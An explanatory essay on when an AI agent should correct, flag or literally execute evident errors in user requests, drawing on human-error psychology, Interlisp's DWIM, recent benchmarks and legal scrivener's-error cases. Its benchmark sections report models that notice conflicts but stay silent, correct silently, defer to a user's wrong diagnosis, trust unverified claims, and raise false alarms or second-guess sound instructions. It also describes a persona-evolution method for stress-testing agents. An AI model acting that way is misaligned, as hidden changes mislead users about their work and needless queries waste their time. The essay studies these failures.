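# Evident errors in user requests: when an AI agent should correct them, flag them or carry them out as written

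## What counts as an evident error, and the possible responses

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions on a person's behalf, such as opening files, sending email, running code and changing records. People instruct it in ordinary language, and their instructions can contain mistyped names, wrong dates, sums that do not add up, or procedures that will not achieve what they want. Some of these errors are evident, meaning that a competent reader can recognise them from the request, its context, or the state of the files and systems it refers to. An agent that recognises such an error has several options, including carrying out the request as written.

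Suppose a self-employed consultant sends an agent this request:

> Email the client Q3_forcast.xlsx and propose a call on Monday 15 December 2026. Invoice 14 days at €350, €4,200 in total. Clean the customer table by deleting every row whose surname occurs twice.

The request contains four errors. It refers to Q3_forcast.xlsx, but the folder holds only Q3_forecast.xlsx. 15 December 2026 is a Tuesday, not the weekday given. Fourteen days at €350 come to €4,900, not the total given. The deletion would remove different customers who share a surname.

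The agent cannot be equally sure that all four are errors. The date is certainly wrong, because 15 December 2026 is not a Monday. The filename is almost certainly wrong too, though the user might have a file with the misspelled name on another machine. The invoice looks like an arithmetic mistake, but there is slight doubt, since a user who had promised the client €700 off might write the same figures. Whether the deletion rule is an error depends on what the user means by "clean". The rule might be exactly right for someone who needs a list without any repeated surnames, but it is wrong for someone who wants to remove duplicate entries, since read literally it also deletes both copies of a true duplicate.

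The number of corrections that fit is separate from how certain the error is. The misnamed file has one possible correction. The date has two, Monday 14 December and Tuesday 15 December, so the agent cannot correct it from the request alone, even though it is the most certain error. The invoice has three, because changing the days to 12, the rate to €300 or the total to €4,900 would make the figures agree. The deletion has no short list of corrections, because one could detect duplicates by email address, customer number, or name and postcode together, or have a person look at each pair.

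### Slips, mistaken plans and gaps

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from other errors, and the distinction applies to user requests. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He worked from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents. In one of his examples, a driver means to stop at the fish shop but follows the habitual route and arrives home without any fish. Norman expressly excluded errors in choosing a goal, making a decision or solving a problem.

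Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, calls those other errors mistakes, which are failures of planning, whereas slips are failures of execution. In a book chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason explains how to tell them apart. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory was at fault. If they went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, it is probably a mistake. When a user delegates a task, the action is writing the request, so a slip is an error in putting an intention into words. With a mistake, the user wrote what they meant, but it will not achieve their aim.

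Two of Reason's medical examples show why slips and mistakes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. In both cases, the pharmacist may receive a legible, well-formed order with a wrong number in it. If the pharmacist asked about the number, the first physician would presumably agree at once that the decimal point is missing, but the second might well defend the figure.

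This distinction matters to an agent because a user who makes a slip already has the right version in mind, so an agent that restores it is carrying out the user's own decision. When the plan itself is mistaken, the user has only an aim in mind, and an agent that changes the plan substitutes its own decision. The filename is a slip, since even a user who cannot spell "forecast" had a particular file in mind, while the surname rule is a mistaken plan. The date could be either, because 15 December fell on a Monday in 2025 and a user who looked at last year's calendar wrote exactly what they were thinking. I would still put it closer to the slips, since the user probably has a particular day in mind.

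A request can contain both kinds of error in the same place. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, from the University of New Mexico, quotes Reason's 1990 definition, under which an error can be a slip whether or not the plan behind it was adequate. If the user had typed "surmane" in the last instruction, correcting the spelling would still have left an instruction to delete the wrong people.

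A request that only leaves something out is a different case. The consultant, for example, gives no hour for the call. Nothing in the text is wrong as a result, so the agent has nothing to correct and can propose a reasonable hour or ask for one. The psychologists classify omissions differently. Norman lists the incomplete specification of an intention among the sources of slips, and Reason holds that omissions are the most frequent type of error. But an agent has a practical reason to separate gaps from errors, because correcting an error always contradicts something the user wrote, while filling a gap does not.

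### Four responses

Once the agent has found that the file is misnamed, it has four basic responses.

- Literal execution means carrying out the request exactly as written. The agent looks for Q3_forcast.xlsx, finds nothing, and reports that the file does not exist.
- Silent correction means doing what the user probably meant without saying that anything was changed. The agent attaches Q3_forecast.xlsx and reports that it has sent the email.
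- Disclosed correction means doing what the user probably meant and saying what was changed. The agent attaches the same file and adds that it found no Q3_forcast.xlsx and used Q3_forecast.xlsx.
- A query means holding the affected step and asking before acting. The agent leaves the email unsent and asks whether the user meant Q3_forecast.xlsx.

A query only has to delay the step it concerns, so the agent can ask about the date and prepare the rest while it waits. The agent can also carry out the request as written and add a warning. Flagging an error means telling the user about it through a disclosed correction, a query or a warning. Every correction, disclosed or not, risks over-correction, which is changing something that the user intended or that had to stay as it was.

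Carrying out the request literally does little harm with the misnamed file because it fails. Doing so with the surname rule is more dangerous because the database will run the command and delete the rows.

### DWIM and its critics

Programmers were arguing about these responses long before language models. Around the end of the 1960s, Warren Teitelman, at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote an error-correction facility called DWIM ("do what I mean") for the firm's version of the programming language Lisp. Sources differ on the date. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates DWIM's introduction to 1968, Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates it to 1970, and a footnote in *A Display Oriented Programmers Assistant* (1977) dates the start of the work to 1969.

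In that history he traces the idea to a Fortran compiler's error message that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He wondered why a compiler that could detect the misspelling didn't go on and compile the program. Then one night, when his teletype keys were sticking and doubling his letters, it occurred to him that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. The competent reader who defines an evident error is similar to that onlooker, but also knows the user's purpose. Without that knowledge, the onlooker could correct the filename but would have no basis for objecting to the surname rule.

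The Lisp interpreter ordinarily stopped with an error when it reached an undefined name. With DWIM switched on, it first passed the name to a correction program, which compared it with a list of names suited to the context. The program measured how far each one differed from what the user had typed, allowing for common typing errors such as doubled letters and transpositions. If the best match was close enough, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and let the computation continue. Otherwise, it showed the user the closest match for approval.

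DWIM was also more careful with stored programs than with typed input. In an example from Teitelman's *Automated programmering* (1972), the user types DEFIN, and DWIM prints "=DEFINE" and proceeds. When the error is in a stored program, DWIM prints its proposed change with a question mark and waits, then goes ahead if the user does not reply within a set time. Users could adjust how often it asked. According to the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, a "trusting" mode made most corrections at once and a "cautious" mode asked first, though some kinds of correction always needed approval and a few trivial ones produced no message. In present terms, DWIM mostly made disclosed corrections and fell back on queries, treating no reply as consent. It also had a rudimentary test for whether only one correction fitted. According to Interlisp documentation from Xerox PARC, if a misspelled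 word typed with a wildcard matched several known words, the user got the reply AMBIGUOUS and no correction was made.

*Evolution of Lisp*, by Gabriel and Steele, reports a complaint that DWIM seemed tuned to the typing mistakes Teitelman himself was prone to, and to no others. Critics said the letters stood for "Do What Teitelman Means". These critics were mostly partisans of a rival dialect, MacLisp, and Gabriel and Steele add "rightly or wrongly", so the complaint is not a measurement of how DWIM performed. It has some support in the design, because DWIM treated a stray 8 as a left parenthesis on the grounds that the two shared a key on the Model 33 teletype. Its maintainers had to change this when keyboards with another layout became common. Teitelman, however, wrote that users could give the spelling corrector their own habits of misspelling, and that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects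 an error". His usage tables cover eight users at several sites, but they count the corrections without counting how many were wrong.

DWIM did make wrong corrections. *Medley Forgiveness*, a beginners' guide in *Medley for the Novice*, says that DWIM might read an unrecognised hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION as a subtraction. The usual defence was that a wrong correction did no harm, because the program had already failed and the user could undo the change. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual gives one exception, a wrong correction that sets off something destructive before the user can interrupt, but says this had not yet happened.

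The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, describes a programmer at Xerox PARC who types "delete *$" to remove old backup files, whose names all end in a dollar sign. There are none. DWIM, an automatic correction feature, announces that it assumes he meant "delete *", which covers every file on the disk, and starts deleting. He stops it after about half a dozen files. Carrying out the command as written would have deleted nothing. DWIM disclosed its correction, but that helped only because he was at the terminal and reacted quickly. The entry gives no date and does not name the programmer, so the story should be treated as folklore rather than history.

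DWIM's more basic limit was that it acted only after something had failed. Teitelman gives the example of a user who removes a property from every member of a list called ELTS and then realises that he meant the list ELEMENTS. Both names are valid, so no error occurs and DWIM does nothing. The user has to notice the mistake and type UNDO. DWIM could have dealt with the first of the consultant's four faults, since it also corrected the names of files that the system failed to find. It could not have caught the other three, because they consist of correctly spelled words and well-formed numbers.

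Teitelman hoped that later versions would represent the intent behind a request, draw inferences and take more initiative. Language models have gone a long way in this direction. They process the weekday together with the date, and the number of days together with the rate and the total, so they can repair input that is well formed but wrong, even when no command has failed. DWIM's errors stayed small because it chose spelling corrections from lists of typically 20 to 50 known words and usually replaced only what the system could not use anyway. The ability to repair well-formed input also lets a language model rewrite any part of a request, including the parts that were right, so its errors can be larger.

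## Noticing the error

DWIM checked for mistakes only after a command had failed, but a language model can check before it acts. Four comparisons will expose most of the evident errors. They range in effort from an almost mechanical check to one that depends on judgment.

### Four checks

An agent can notice some errors by checking whether the names in a request match things that exist. If a user asks it to attach Q3_forcast.xlsx, the attempt to open the file fails, and a directory listing then shows Q3_forecast.xlsx. This takes almost no extra work, because the agent has to open the file anyway to attach it. The same check works for email addresses, customer numbers and column names.

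An agent can find the errors in the date and the invoice by checking whether the parts of the request agree. This takes only a calendar and a multiplication, but nothing forces the agent to do it, since an email that proposes a call on the wrong weekday can be sent as easily as a correct one. The agent also can't tell from this check which part is wrong.

Earlier messages can sometimes show where the error is, or that there isn't one. If the client wrote last week that Tuesday suited her, the date is right and the weekday is wrong. A quotation for 12 days would explain the invoice, and a promise of €700 off would show that the invoice contains no error. Searching the mail requires access and takes longer than checking a multiplication. The agent may also find an arrangement that the user has since changed.

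The deletion rule passes all three checks, unless the mail mentions it. To object to the rule, the agent needs to know that unrelated people share surnames and that a business rarely wants to lose customers for that reason. It can then test its suspicion by counting the rows the rule would delete and seeing whether their email addresses differ. But general knowledge is the weakest ground for an objection, because a model's knowledge stops at some date and a user who mentions an unfamiliar product may be describing something newer.

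### How often models notice unprompted

Most tests of error detection tell the model to look for errors, which users seldom do. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) leaves that instruction out. It gave 13 models short questions containing an error, mixed with an equal number of questions without one, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer pointed the error out. One question states that Ortegal, a district in Galicia, has three municipalities, names one of them and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four, but GPT-4o named two without mentioning the error, and one of the two is not in Ortegal.

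The study reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's flags that were right with the share of errors it flagged. The 13 models averaged 47.0 for detecting errors and 22.6 for correcting them accurately. Claude 3.5 had the best detection score, 64.0. Scores varied widely by type of error. GPT-4o scored 73.0 on factual errors, 41.5 on logical errors and 40.6 on missing information, but only 6.5 on spelling, grammar and punctuation mistakes.

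That last figure overstates the problem. If a user misspells a word in a trivia question and the model gives the answer they wanted without mentioning the misspelling, the benchmark counts this as a failure to detect the error. GPT-4o scored higher for correcting language errors accurately (13.3) than for detecting them, which suggests that it corrected some of them silently. Silent correction would be less welcome if the misspelled word were the name of a file to send to a client.

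Three worked examples in the prompt raised the detection score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 42.1 to 82.0. Training on the benchmark's own data raised the score of the larger Qwen 2.5 32B from 51.1 to 97.9. The gain from training may overstate how much better the model became at noticing errors, because Zeng and colleagues took their sound questions from TriviaQA, an existing quiz collection, and generated the faulty ones with GPT-4o. A model could raise its score by learning to tell the two sources apart.

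The consultant's date and invoice are contradictions within the request. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of error. The researchers prepared 100 writing tasks, such as emails and travel plans, with several requirements each, then added one that contradicted an earlier one. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. They first asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 91.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3.

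The models then received conflicting instructions and were asked only to carry them out. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about them in 45% of cases, asking about them in 36% and disclosing a correction in 9%.

He and colleagues conclude that models recognise conflicts but fail to mention them. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because asking a model whether there is a conflict directs its attention to conflicts. A model that wrote the email without comment may have noticed the conflict and not mentioned it, just as some models recognise a user's wrong diagnosis and follow it anyway. It may also never have made the comparison needed to notice the conflict. The user gets the same email in both cases, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

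Models were less likely to acknowledge a problem when a request contained fewer conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. A user who makes a single mistake is therefore less likely to be told about it than one who makes several. When models did not mention a conflict, they tended to satisfy whichever requirement came later. If they do the same with invoices, they would keep the consultant's €4,200 total because it comes last.

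Results on programming tasks are worse, though the models are older. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in two standard sets of Python exercises to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Five researchers checked the rewrites. Seven models then sorted 300 original and 300 altered descriptions into clear and unclear. They scored between −0.10 and 0.47 on a correlation scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked what was wrong with a description, the models almost always gave unclear or irrelevant explanations.

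The same models also wrote the programs. On one of the two sets, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original exercises and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the tests followed the original description and a model given two incompatible statements may reasonably have picked the wrong one. A model that asked which statement to follow would also have failed, because only code could pass. But GPT-4 evidently did not ask very often, as 95% of its answers to the contradictory exercises were programs that ran, most of which gave wrong results.

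### Newer models

The newest model in those three studies dates from September 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. More recent work covers agents that handle files and tools. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman studied data preparation, where an agent turns raw files into a table ready for analysis. The files contain hazards such as mixed units, gaps in coverage, or a list of companies that leaves out those that failed. Some versions of each task name a hazard in the instructions and others name none, so the benchmark can measure how well agents discover a hazard separately from how well they handle one the user has pointed out.

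Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 57% of the unnamed hazards and 76% of the named ones. Chen and Arifuzzaman then had the model write a short plan of the goals, likely input files and topics to cover before starting, and added a check of the finished answer. The rates rose to 74% for unnamed hazards and 93% for named ones. The plan helped the model find unnamed hazards about as much as naming them did. Most of the improvement in task scores came from the plan and from more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers, and very little came from the final check.

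Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always reported a units problem but almost never reported that a file's layout differed from its own documentation, missing this in 36 of 37 runs between them. The remedy, planning, did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Every dataset contains a real hazard and the rates count only hazards found, so the study cannot show how often the planning agent would warn about clean data.

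An agent may also fail to notice an error because it takes the user's word for something it could have looked up. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, found agents doing this. Their program repeatedly rewrites the personality of a simulated user, keeping the versions that make an agent fail more often and rejecting those that make the task impossible. They tested seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on four kinds of task. Success rates fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. Human reviewers found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143 of the 150 failures they examined.

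Xie and colleagues compared 139 failed runs of GPT-5.4 with successful runs on the same tasks. When the simulated user gave little information or left the agent's assumptions uncorrected, the agent frequently trusted an unverified report from the user. The comparison shows only an association, and because the program had searched for difficult users, it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary ones. It does show that a recent model can still skip a check it could have made. The consultant's "14 days" is also an unverified report, and an agent with access to the timesheet could check it before deciding which of the three figures is wrong.

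Developers say newer models do better. Chen and Arifuzzaman point to Anthropic's May 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, which advertises an improved ability to flag uncertain items for human review. This is the company's description of its own product, and it would be more informative with a figure for how often the model flags items that are fine.

### False alarms

Most requests contain no slip, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many false flags. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 contain a slip. It catches 80% of the slips and wrongly flags 4% of the other requests. That gives 40 true flags and 38 false ones (4% of 950), so about half of the flags are correct.

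In general, if a share *p* of requests contain a slip, and the agent flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these numbers, catching every slip would raise the share of correct flags from 51% to 57%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 68%. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests contained a slip, the original agent would produce 8 true flags and about 40 false ones. The 5% in the example is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how often people's requests to agents contain slips, but the pattern holds whenever slips are uncommon.

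To get models to mention errors, He and colleagues added an instruction to check for conflicts and ask the user about any they found. They then tested four models on 100 instructions that each contained one conflict and 100 that contained none.

| Model | Told the user of a conflict, without the added instruction | Told the user of a conflict, with it | Queried a conflict-free request, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
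| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

Without the added instruction, none of the four models queried a conflict-free request. With it, GPT-4o found nearly every conflict but also flagged 40 instructions that had none. Its F1 score of 81.4 looks respectable because half of the test instructions contained a conflict. If only 5% of requests did, the same model would produce 48 true flags and 380 false ones per 1,000 requests, and a user would soon stop reading them. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a single F1 score from a balanced test isn't enough to tell.

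Querying a sound instruction takes some of the user's time, but an agent that departs from it on a mistaken suspicion may fail at the task. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with both sound and faulty instructions, using a benchmark called MIRAGE. It gives an agent a clear goal and a guide to reaching it, such as directions through a village, a recipe, or a plan for a dungeon game. The guide is correct in some runs, while in others the researchers left out a step, inserted a false detail, made the wording vague, or changed the surroundings so that a correct guide no longer fitted, for example by blocking a road. The goal stays the same in every run, and the agent can always reach it.

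In the dungeon game, false details in the guide cut GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 70% to 12%. With no guide, it succeeded in 16% of runs. Ignoring a false guide would therefore have raised its success rate by 4 percentage points, while ignoring a correct one would have lowered it by 54. On those figures, ignoring all guides would help overall only if more than nine in ten were false. In the village, even false directions were far better than none, with success rates of 72% and 30% respectively.

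Agents sometimes noticed a flaw and still failed to get around it. In a cooking task, the guide said to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn was not ripe. The agent then found corn for sale at the store, but it went on without buying any because the guide said that corn came from the farm.

Fu and colleagues also tried warning agents that the guide might be flawed and showing them an example of recovery. In cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing, success rose from 48% to 60%. Where the recipe was perfect, it fell from 65% to 58%, because agents began to second-guess accurate instructions. With a gain of 12 points and a loss of 7, the warning would raise overall success only if more than about 37% of recipes had this flaw. In a navigation task with miscounted steps, success fell from 22% to 16% with the warning. Differences of a few points could be chance, but the false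 queries in ConInstruct fit the same pattern, in which general suspicion makes an agent catch some errors but also doubt things that are right.

### Testing slips and intended requests together

An agent that flags everything will catch every slip, so it will score well on a test made up only of faulty requests. Adding ordinary, correct requests helps but does not make the test hard enough, because the requests most likely to trigger a false alarm are odd ones that the user meant. A fair test would pair each slip with an odd but intended request that resembles it as closely as possible.

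Three of the consultant's instructions can be paired without changing a word:

| Wording of the request | An error when | Intended when |
|---|---|---|
| Email Q3_forcast.xlsx | the folder holds only Q3_forecast.xlsx | the folder holds both files, and the misspelled one is the client's version |
| 14 days at €350, €4,200 in total | the client's written order is for 12 days | an earlier message promises the client €700 off |
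| Delete every row whose surname occurs twice | the user wants to remove duplicate entries | the user has explained that no surname in the list may repeat |

Pairing the date error with a request that only looks wrong requires different wording, because no context can make 15 December 2026 a Monday. The paired request could be for a call on Sunday 13 December with a client in a country where Sunday is a working day.

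An agent would score a point only when it handled both members of a pair correctly, so an agent that flagged everything or nothing would score zero. If success on one member were independent of success on the other, the agent in the base-rate example would get 77% of pairs right (0.80 × 0.96), and GPT-4o, when instructed to look for conflicts, would get 58% (0.96 × 0.60). Both figures are probably too high, because they use false-alarm rates for ordinary requests, and odd requests should be harder. The results should also include the two error rates separately, so anyone can work out what share of flags would be correct for their own users.

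ConInstruct and *When Prompts Go Wrong* compare each faulty instruction with its sound original, and MIRAGE compares correct and flawed guides to the same kinds of task. Because the sound versions are ordinary, these comparisons cannot show whether a model distinguishes an error from an unusual wish. *Mis-prompt* does not pair its faulty questions with sound versions, and the data-preparation benchmark has no clean datasets.

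The two cases in a pair must also differ in something the agent can see. If the consultant had agreed the €700 discount by phone and no message mentioned it, an agent that could see only the request and the mail could not tell the intended invoice from the mistaken one. Flagging the mismatch would then be reasonable in both cases, and a test should not count it as a false alarm.

### Errors that leave no trace

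Some slips produce a request that looks normal. If the consultant had typed Q2_forecast.xlsx by mistake and the folder held a file of that name, the agent would find the file and see nothing in the request that was inconsistent or at odds with general knowledge. Teitelman's user made the same kind of slip by naming the wrong list. Benchmarks leave such cases out because they can only include errors that a reader can identify. An agent that catches 80% of the slips in a benchmark will therefore catch a smaller share of the slips that people make in practice.

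The English case of *Williams v Williams* [2024] EWHC 733 (Fam) shows how much damage an error can do. In October 2023, staff at Vardags, Mrs Williams's solicitors, meant to apply for a final divorce order for a different client but opened the Williams file in the online portal and submitted the application there. The system granted the order within 21 minutes, ending the marriage before the couple had settled their finances. The firm discovered the mistake two days later and asked the court to undo the order.

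Nothing in the application was false or contradictory. The couple's divorce was under way, the firm represented the wife, and she was by then eligible to apply for a final order. The finances were unsettled, which might have made a careful colleague wonder, since lawyers often wait for a settlement before applying. But applying earlier is lawful, and some clients want it. The error could be found only by comparing the application with the client's instructions, which the firm had but the portal did not.

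Sir Andrew McFarlane, the President of the Family Division, refused to set the divorce order aside. He did not accept that the firm had merely clicked the wrong button, because the portal takes users through a series of screens before the final one. The firm had general authority to act for Mrs Williams, so the court was entitled to rely on its application even though she had never asked for it. He also gave weight to the public interest in the certainty and finality of divorce orders.

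## How clear a slip must be before it is corrected: the scrivener's-error doctrine

The court in *Williams* had to decide whether to undo the effects of a mistake. Courts more often face a mistake in the wording of a document, and have to choose between applying the words as they stand and reading them as the author meant to write them. Lawyers call a drafting or copying slip in a legal text a scrivener's error, after the clerks who used to write out documents by hand. The tests judges have developed for when they may correct one carry over to user requests quite well, because a judge with a faulty statute has much the same materials as an agent with a faulty request: a text, related documents, and general knowledge of what people in the author's position want.

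### Statutes

The accepted view in the United States is that a court may correct a slip in a statute only if the mistake is "absolutely clear". The worry, as Doerfler (2016) explains in *The Scrivener's Error*, is that a court correcting a less certain error might be rewriting the law when it thinks it is repairing a technical mistake. Stated this briefly, the standard does not specify whether it must be clear that a mistake happened, what the legislature meant to write, or both.

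The House of Lords, in *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), was more specific. The claimants had sued over a missing consignment of nickel, and one defendant asked the judge to halt the lawsuit because the parties had agreed to arbitrate in the Netherlands. The judge refused, and the defendant wanted to appeal. Before 1996 it could have done so with permission, but the Arbitration Act 1996 had replaced a paragraph in an older statute. Read literally, the new paragraph barred appeals from every High Court decision under the first part of the 1996 Act unless that part provided for one, and the section on halting lawsuits did not mention appeals.

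Lord Nicholls, with whom the other four judges agreed, concluded that the drafter had slipped. Parliament had labelled the amendment "consequential", meaning that it only adjusted older law to fit the new Act, but read literally it abolished a right of appeal. None of the government papers and committee reports that discussed the bill clause by clause had suggested abolishing that right. The literal reading would also have meant that the Act restricted some appeals in plain words but abolished others without saying so, which would be a strange way to draft. The court therefore read the bar as covering only decisions under those sections that mention an appeal.

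Before a court adds, removes or replaces words in a statute, Lord Nicholls held, it must be "abundantly sure" of three things:

1. what the provision was for;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed to achieve this by inadvertence;
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted if it had noticed the error, though not necessarily the exact words.

He called the third condition crucial, because a court that knows only that something went wrong would have to invent the law. Even when all three conditions hold, a court may leave the text uncorrected if the change would be too large or too far from the original wording, or if the subject demands a strict reading, as criminal law does.

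The second condition draws the same distinction as Reason does between slips and mistakes. If Parliament had meant to abolish the appeal, however unwisely, there would have been no inadvertence for the court to correct.

### "Not less than 7 days"

It can be hard to agree that a slip is clear even when nearly everyone thinks there is one, as happened with the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005. The Act lets defendants move certain large lawsuits from state to federal court. If the other side asks the federal judge to send the case back, whoever loses on that question may ask a court of appeals to review the decision. The Act allowed this if the application came "not less than 7 days after entry of the order", which literally meant that the loser had to wait a week and could then apply at any time. Most readers assumed Congress had meant "not more than", since the same provision gave the court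 of appeals only 60 days to decide.

The Ninth Circuit faced the question in *Amalgamated Transit Union Local 1309 v. Laidlaw Transit Services, Inc.* (2006). A union and 15 workers had sued two transit companies over meal and rest breaks. They lost a dispute over which court should hear the case, and the order was entered on 5 October 2005. Six days later they filed a notice of appeal in the wrong court, and they did not file a proper petition until 17 November, 43 days after the order. The petition seemed to be in time if "less" was read literally, but it was about five weeks late if "less" was read as "more".

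The three judges read "less" as "more". They could see no purpose in a rule that made people wait a week and then set no deadline, and a Senate committee report described the period as a limit of seven days. They admitted to being "somewhat troubled" about replacing a word that both houses had passed with its opposite. They also decided not to penalize the workers for following the statute as printed, so they treated the early notice and the late petition as a single application made in time and let the appeal go ahead.

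Other judges on the Ninth Circuit wanted to rehear the case, and when the vote failed, Judge Jay Bybee wrote a dissent for six of them. He accepted that courts may repair clerical errors, such as misplaced punctuation, a reference to the wrong subsection, or a provision that required a certificate "upon request of the … request" where the first "request" should have been "receipt". Those errors are visible in the text, but "not less than 7 days", he argued, is grammatical and anyone can understand it. He listed four other statutes in which Congress had used the same form of words without setting a latest date. He also pointed out that the Senate report was dated ten days after the President signed the Act, so nobody could have read it before voting for the Act. Someone might have changed the word deliberately at the last moment.

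The first argument would rule out many real slips, because a wrong word often produces a perfectly good sentence. Q2_forecast.xlsx is a well-formed filename whether or not the user meant Q3. The list of statutes is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four require officials to wait at least a certain number of days before reporting to Congress but set no deadline. It is hard to see why Congress would want that, so those provisions may well contain the same slip. The point about the Senate report is stronger, but the three judges had also cited a statement in the Congressional Record that an appeal would take no more than 77 days. They took this to mean 7 days to apply, 60 to decide and 10 for an extension, which adds up to a limit of 77 only if seven days is the maximum time to apply. The page numbers place the statement before the Senate's vote.

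Two years later the Seventh Circuit, another federal court of appeals, disagreed in *Spivey v. Vertrue* (2008). According to CAFA Law Blog's *The 7th Circuit Refuses to Follow Animal Farm*, Vertrue's lawyer mailed the petition on the seventh day and it arrived on the tenth, so it was late if "less" meant "more". Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that many members of Congress had probably wanted a short deadline, but held that this did not entitle a court to read a clear text as its opposite. He compared such a reading to the changing commandments on the barn wall in *Animal Farm*.

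He also removed much of the case for a correction. The other courts had assumed that the literal reading left no deadline. But Costello (2008), a lawyer who welcomed the decision, explains that the general rules for federal appeals normally set a 30-day limit when a statute gives none for an application of this kind. The literal reading therefore gave a strange but workable result. Costello credits the point to a law professor, Adam Steinman, who had published it the year before.

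The Ninth Circuit had quoted that rule in its order, a few pages before saying that the statute set no upper limit. Neither the judges who corrected the word nor those who dissented applied the rule to the deadline. If they had, the workers' petition would have been late on the literal reading too, because 43 days is more than 30. An agent can make the same error by concluding that a request makes no sense as written when something it has already read, such as a standing instruction or an earlier message, supplies what seems to be missing.

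The practical stakes were small. Judge Easterbrook observed that none of the five courts that favoured "more" had dismissed an application as late. Congress settled the matter in 2009 by changing the phrase to "not more than 10 days", in an act that adjusted many federal deadlines to a new way of counting days that includes weekends. The new period is about as long as the Ninth Circuit's seven court days, which usually come to between nine and eleven calendar days. The amendment is good evidence that the courts guessed correctly that Congress had originally meant "more", though it isn't proof, because a later Congress may simply have preferred a deadline.

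### Contracts

By the time a contract reaches court, the parties usually disagree about what it means. In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), a House of Lords case, they disagreed about a payment formula. Chartbrook owned a site in Wandsworth, London, and Persimmon agreed to build on it, sell the flats and pay Chartbrook for the land. Part of the payment was a fixed sum based on floor area, called the "Minimum Guaranteed Residential Unit Value", which came to £53,438 for a flat of 700 square feet. The contract defined an additional payment to Chartbrook as "23.4% of the price achieved for each Residential Unit in excess of" this minimum value, less "Costs and Incentives".

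The costs and incentives were extras that Persimmon might offer to attract a buyer. Leaving them aside, and writing *P* for the price of a 700-square-foot flat, the two sides read the formula like this:

- Chartbrook: 23.4% × (*P* − £53,438)
- Persimmon: (23.4% × *P*) − £53,438, or nothing if the result is negative

The only difference is whether one subtracts the fixed sum before or after taking the percentage. Three possible sale prices show how much this matters:

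| Sale price | Additional payment, Chartbrook's reading | Additional payment, Persimmon's reading |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £34,296 | £0 |
| £250,000 | £45,996 | £5,062 |
| £300,000 | £57,696 | £16,762 |

Over the whole development, with the costs and incentives included, the additional payment was £4,484,862 on Chartbrook's reading and £897,051 on Persimmon's.

Ordinary grammar supports Chartbrook's reading, and the trial judge and two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal decided for Chartbrook. The House of Lords decided for Persimmon. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, thought that the literal formula made no commercial sense. On Chartbrook's reading, the additional payment was due whenever a flat sold for more than £53,438. When the parties signed, they expected a flat of that size to sell for around £200,000, so the payment was practically certain, although the contract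 elsewhere referred to the date of this payment "if any". Chartbrook replied that the market might have collapsed. Lord Hoffmann answered that parties guarding against a collapse would have guessed at a round number such as £50,000 or £60,000, and that a figure as exact as £53,438 could only have come from a careful estimate of the land's value. He concluded that £53,438 was a minimum price for the land and that the additional payment was due only if 23.4% of the sale price came to more, which for such a flat meant a price above about £228,000.

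Lord Hoffmann took the test from an earlier judge, who had said that a court can correct a mistake by interpretation if the mistake is clear on the face of the document and it is also clear what correction would cure it. He added two qualifications. Correcting a document is part of interpreting it, since both are attempts to find what the parties meant. And in deciding whether a mistake is clear "on the face of the document", the judge must also consider the background. Once both conditions hold, there is no limit to the "red ink" a court may use. This is more generous than the approach to statutes in *Inco Europe*, where a large change to the wording was itself a reason to refuse. The difference makes sense because everyone has to obey a statute and most people see only its words, while the parties to a contract usually know what their deal was about.

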